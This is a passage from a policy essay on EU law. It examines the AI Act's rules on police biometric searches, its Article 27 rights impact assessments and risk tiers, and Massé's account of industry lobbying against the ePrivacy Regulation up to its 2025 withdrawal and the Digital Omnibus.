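The Act treats searches of recorded footage much more leniently. Police must ask for authorisation before the search or within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*, a copy of the legal text. This exception could cover a large share of ordinary searches, such as running a robber's face from a shop camera through a database.

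CDT Europe, a digital rights group, called the distinction between live and later use "arbitrary" in a briefing, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. The group warned that police could stockpile images and search them later. The distinction has some basis, since live identification lets police stop a person on the spot, and later searches can start from a known crime. But a protester who fears that police will identify them may find a search the next day just as frightening.

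The Digital Omnibus postponed these limits on later searches, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027. If a police force's system is already on the market by then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of that package, gives the force until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. Other laws on police data apply in the meantime.

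### A limited impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is the closest provision to the essay's main remedy but narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty covers only listed high-risk uses, and within those it applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

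A city that uses AI to decide on benefits and a bank that uses it to score borrowers must therefore each do an assessment. A retailer that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to, although hiring is on the high-risk list. The essay's plan would require one from all three.

Under Article 27, the organisation using the system must describe who the system could affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The organisation must then send the results to a regulator. Article 27 does not require independent experts, publication, the regulator's approval or proof that the system respects human rights. The organisation must update the assessment when circumstances change, which partly meets the demand for regular review.

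The Omnibus postponed this duty too, and made it easier to fulfil. Organisations can now copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment or refer to them. This is close to what Access Now accepted in August 2021, though campaigners may see it as a step backwards.

### Do risk tiers keep the law proportionate?

The best argument for risk tiers is that most AI systems threaten nobody's rights. The essay's plan would require a human rights assessment for a spam filter as well as a welfare-fraud detector. Small companies would spend time and money on paperwork, and regulators would have less time for the dangerous cases. If everyone has to fill in the same form, many people will also stop taking it seriously.

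The postponement gives this argument some support. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a duty covering every AI system would have needed far more preparation. However, the problem of misclassification remains. A short check for every system, with a full assessment only where the check finds a possible effect on rights, might meet both concerns. This approach is compatible with the essay, which calls for clear criteria on when a system significantly affects people.

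### Is the AI Act a rights law at all?

Some scholarship suggests that Massé and her colleagues lost the larger argument for a law built on rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that the duties on providers of high-risk systems mainly serve the EU's internal market, by setting one standard so that AI products can move freely between countries. It interprets Article 27 differently, as a minimum that national authorities may exceed. On that reading, a government could ask more of its own public bodies but could not add to the duties on providers.

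The Act's legal basis also fits the essay's complaint that the Commission put innovation and the uptake of AI first. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU's power over data protection supports only the rules on certain police uses, including remote identification. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights and often protects people through market rules.

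Rodelli of Access Now raised a different objection, telling Computer Weekly that the final text created "a separate parallel framework" for police and migration authorities, and that migrants and racialised people would suffer first. If rights apply at every level of risk, it is hard to justify weaker protection for the people the state has the most power over.

### The bans in practice

Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025, six months after they took effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under the bans.

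The EU can extend the list of bans, as it did with the December 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, but only by passing another law. Access Now had asked for a quicker procedure in 2021. The new bans also depend partly on safeguards, since a company may sell a general image generator that could produce such material if it has adequate measures to prevent this. The law therefore separates bans from risk reduction less neatly than the essay did.

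Enforcement may be difficult because many countries divide the work between several regulators. Access Now warned in April 2021 that overlapping authorities could cause confusion. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would have the central bank enforce the bans in financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission enforce those in employment, and the media regulator enforce some of those on online platforms. The Data Protection Commission would enforce "certain parts" of the bans, but the bill did not specify which parts.

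## How did Massé think industry lobbying weakened EU privacy law?

Massé thought companies had far more influence over EU lawmaking than campaigners did and used it to weaken the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. She showed that the proposal lost important protections shortly before publication, but she did not show that lobbyists caused the change. Other evidence makes her explanation plausible, though governments also had their own reasons to weaken the law.

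### What the regulation would have protected

The Commission wanted the regulation to replace a 2002 directive that protects the confidentiality of calls and messages and sets the EU's rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices. The directive bound telecoms operators but not newer services such as WhatsApp and Skype. The regulation would have covered both.

If a woman phones a cancer clinic every week, her phone company can learn something about her health from the metadata (who she contacts, when and from where) without listening to a call. The GDPR sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. The European Data Protection Supervisor argued that ePrivacy law should never let companies use metadata on that ground, according to *Shutting down ePrivacy*, a 2018 article by Corporate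 Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

### Massé's comparison of two drafts

A leaked draft of the proposal appeared on Politico's website around 12 December 2016, and the Commission published the final version on 10 January 2017. Two weeks later Massé compared them in Access Now's *Chronicle of an EU e-Privacy Foretold* (2017), a post that she alone signed. She objected to three changes:

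| | Leaked draft | Published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy settings | Makers of software and hardware must consider privacy from the start and set the strictest settings by default | Covers only software, and invites companies to offer different settings |
| Metadata | A longer list of protected data | A shorter list, without data that identifies a person's devices |
| Remedies | NGOs and consumer groups can represent users before courts and authorities | They cannot |

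Massé blamed industry lobbying for weakening EU privacy law, writing that "Brussels is where lobbying dreams often come true". She still supported the reform because a regulation would give people the same protection in every EU country.

Her description of the new privacy settings is a little harsh. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the published proposal required users to choose a privacy setting for new software, so companies would have had to do more than offer an option.

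More importantly, comparing drafts cannot show who changed the text. Massé wrote that Commission departments from Home Affairs to Research had reviewed it between drafts, and any of them could have had objections unrelated to industry. Evidence that lobbying mattered would have to show what companies asked for, when, and whether officials acted on those requests.

Corporate Europe Observatory gathered evidence on the first two points in October 2017. It counted at least 41 lobby meetings on ePrivacy with senior Commission figures in 2016, 36 of them with corporate interests. On 19 December that year, a week after the leak, at least 14 trade associations met Andrus Ansip, one of the commissioners responsible. On 22 December, publishers and advertisers wrote to Ansip and Oettinger to object to the plans on browser settings and privacy by design. The strict default settings had been removed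 less than three weeks later.

Evidence on the third point is missing. After four months, the Commission had not answered a request for minutes of the meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory admitted that it was "impossible to say exactly" what effect the lobbying had. The timing suggests that lobbying probably contributed to the change in default settings. But the Commission refused the publishers' and advertisers' first request, which was to scrap the ePrivacy rules entirely.

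### From Parliament to the member states

Lobbyists had less success in Parliament. Marju Lauristin, the member in charge of the proposal, and her staff held more than 140 meetings with lobbyists on all sides, and members tabled over 800 amendments. In October 2017 the civil liberties committee nevertheless voted 31 to 24 for privacy by default in software and a ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. The full Parliament backed negotiations on that basis a week later.

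Access Now's May 2019 post *The EU ePrivacy saga* describes what happened next. It appears on Massé's Access Now profile but has no byline, so it counts as the organisation's position.

According to the post, lobbyists turned to the Council once Parliament had finished. Advertisers and some publishers persuaded member states to remove measures on privacy settings from the Council's draft. Technology companies and telecoms operators wanted more freedom to use communications data without consent, arguing that this would help innovation and the fight against crime.

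Corporate Europe Observatory's anonymous interviews with national officials in 2018 support part of this account. One official said 99% of the lobbying on the file came from industry. Another said lobbyists' draft wording could be useful because it sped up the work.

In December 2017 publishers and advertisers asked the Council to delete Article 10, on privacy settings. A Council draft of May 2018 reduced the article to a reminder that such settings existed. That July, many delegations supported deleting it, according to Agence Europe's *Council shifting towards scrapping of privacy setting provisions in ePrivacy*. This is stronger evidence than Massé's comparison because there was a written demand and later texts moved towards meeting it. Even so, some governments may simply have agreed with the publishers.

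Access Now also blamed governments for wanting data retention, which requires operators to keep records of people's communications for the police. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled out indiscriminate retention. A document that Access Now obtained showed that member states wanted an ePrivacy law that "leaves the door open" to new retention laws. Access Now concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of political will in some member states.

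On 22 November 2019 the member states rejected a compromise text by 14 to nine, according to Agence Europe's *Member States do not agree on ePrivacy Regulation*. In Access Now's *EU states vote on ePrivacy reform*, Massé blamed the governments: "EU states turned it into a surveillance toolkit". She urged them to resume negotiations. Access Now disliked the text but thought the states should have adopted a position so that negotiations with Parliament could start.

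Baker's *How the ePrivacy Regulation talks failed ... again* gives several reasons for the deadlock. The biggest was a dispute over whether and how the law should let companies process communications data to prevent the spread of child abuse images. Member states were also concerned about cookie walls, data retention and how enforcement authorities would work together. Advertisers and publishers had an obvious interest in cookie walls, but corporate lobbying explains the other disputes less well.

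Access Now had given a similar warning in 2015, when its European policy manager said that member states were "gutting" the GDPR, according to Scoop's *European privacy reform is broken badly*. The GDPR was still being negotiated at the time. The EU adopted it a year later, and Massé came to call it a legislative success.

### Industry's replies

Publishers' best argument was financial. At an event that IAPP covered, Xavier Bouckaert, head of Roularta Media Group, said his company depended on data-driven advertising and needed to pay its journalists fairly. A study for the German government predicted that German digital advertising budgets would fall by about a third in the short term. That figure may be too high, because the study drew only on consultations with the publishing, media and advertising sectors.

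Advertising can work without tracking people. A sports site, for example, can advertise running shoes because they suit the subject of the page. PageFair, an advertising company that worked this way, supported the regulation subject to a small amendment. Such adverts may not earn every newspaper as much as adverts that track readers.

Publishers also worried that consent through browsers would make Google more powerful, since Google makes a popular browser. This competition concern is reasonable, although Google's trade associations were also lobbying against strict rules.

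Another industry argument was that the GDPR already gave enough protection. Townsend Feehan, the head of the advertising group IAB Europe, told IAPP that the GDPR made secret tracking illegal. But a company can be open about tracking and still not ask for consent. Telecoms operators complained that ePrivacy law restricted them more than their online competitors. In 2018 their associations, including the mobile industry group GSMA, asked ministers to allow more flexible use of metadata, which they said could benefit society while keeping privacy protection high.

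Companies may lawfully argue their case, and they sometimes raise real problems. Microsoft reportedly warned disability groups that people using speech-to-text software on Skype might have to disclose their disability in order to consent. Members of Parliament spotted the issue and proposed a simple amendment, so lawmakers could deal with it without weakening the rest of the law.

Access Now also lobbied, sending the Council recommendations in May 2019, and it sometimes worked with companies. Thirteen signatories to the December 2018 letter supporting the reform came from industry, according to epicenter.works' *Open letter to EU member states from consumer groups, NGOs and industry* (2018). They included Brave, ProtonMail and Qwant, which advertise their privacy protections and could gain customers from stricter rules. In Access Now's *Consumer groups, NGOs and industry jointly urge Council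 to advance ePrivacy reform* (2018), Massé said people often portrayed industry and civil society as opponents, but the letter showed they agreed on the need for reform.

Massé's complaint therefore makes most sense as one about unequal access and secrecy. In 2017 she asked for open negotiations with enough input from people outside industry. The Council did not meet that standard, because its working party on ePrivacy kept no minutes and the EU's lobbying register did not cover companies' contacts with national governments.

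### The 2025 withdrawal

The Council of the EU's *Confidentiality of electronic communications* (2021) announced that the member states had finally agreed on a position in February 2021. Access Now called the agreement "underwhelming". The EDPB's *Statement 03/2021 on the ePrivacy Regulation* (2021) welcomed it as a step forward but warned that the regulation must not lower people's existing protection.

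Parliament and the Council never reached a deal, and in February 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. It saw no prospect of agreement and considered the text outdated, according to *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. EDRi's *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025) blamed pressure from companies and from governments with national security concerns, much as Access Now had in 2019.

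Patrick Breyer, a campaigner and former member of Parliament, saw some benefit in the withdrawal. He argues in *ePrivacy Regulation* that keeping the 2002 directive prevented a reform that would have reduced protection. The directive still applies, so companies that wanted to abolish the ePrivacy rules did not succeed either.

### The Digital Omnibus

Nine months later, the Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the ePrivacy directive in the Digital Omnibus. Massé had advised against reopening the GDPR, but she has made no known public comment on this package. The member states' position of October 2026 differs from the proposal on several points, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*:

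| | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrow the definition, so that some data without names attached falls outside the GDPR | Keep the definition; the EDPB advises on how to make data harder to trace to a person |
| AI training | Make it easier to use personal data without consent | Allow it where a company has a legitimate interest, with a right to object |
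| Cookies | People set a preference once, for example in their browser, and websites must respect it | Reject this; let websites use more cookies without consent, such as those for counting visitors |

Civil society groups liked only the browser setting, which revived part of the idea behind Article 10. Germany and France opposed the setting, warning of harm to the European economy. Germany voted against the member states' final position, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first.

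Supporters see the package as overdue simplification. Irish ministers, who led the negotiations, said it would cut costs for business while keeping privacy standards high. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) wanted it to go further. He argued that AI companies cannot avoid collecting some sensitive data when they train on large parts of the web, so lawmakers need to settle when this is legal. He also wanted to repeal the separate consent rule for cookies and leave them to the GDPR, which is close to what trade associations wanted in 2016.

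Critics fear that the Commission's proposal would weaken people's rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor said that the Commission's definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A European Trade Union Institute study, which *Digitaler Omnibus* lists in November 2026, concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have defended their rights at work by requesting their data.

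The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, argued in January 2026 that the package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies. It also reports their estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. Spending reflects how hard companies tried but doesn't show whether they succeeded. The member states sided with the data protection authorities on the definition of personal data.

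Negotiations with the Council can't start until Parliament agrees on its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

Massé has made no known public statement about lobbying on the AI Act. The closest is a 2021 essay she wrote with Hidvegi and Leufer, whose summary warns against leaving risk reduction to companies "with a vested interest in these systems". That warning concerns companies judging their own products, not influencing lawmakers. Her criticism of the ePrivacy lobbying therefore does not establish her view of lobbying on the AI Act.
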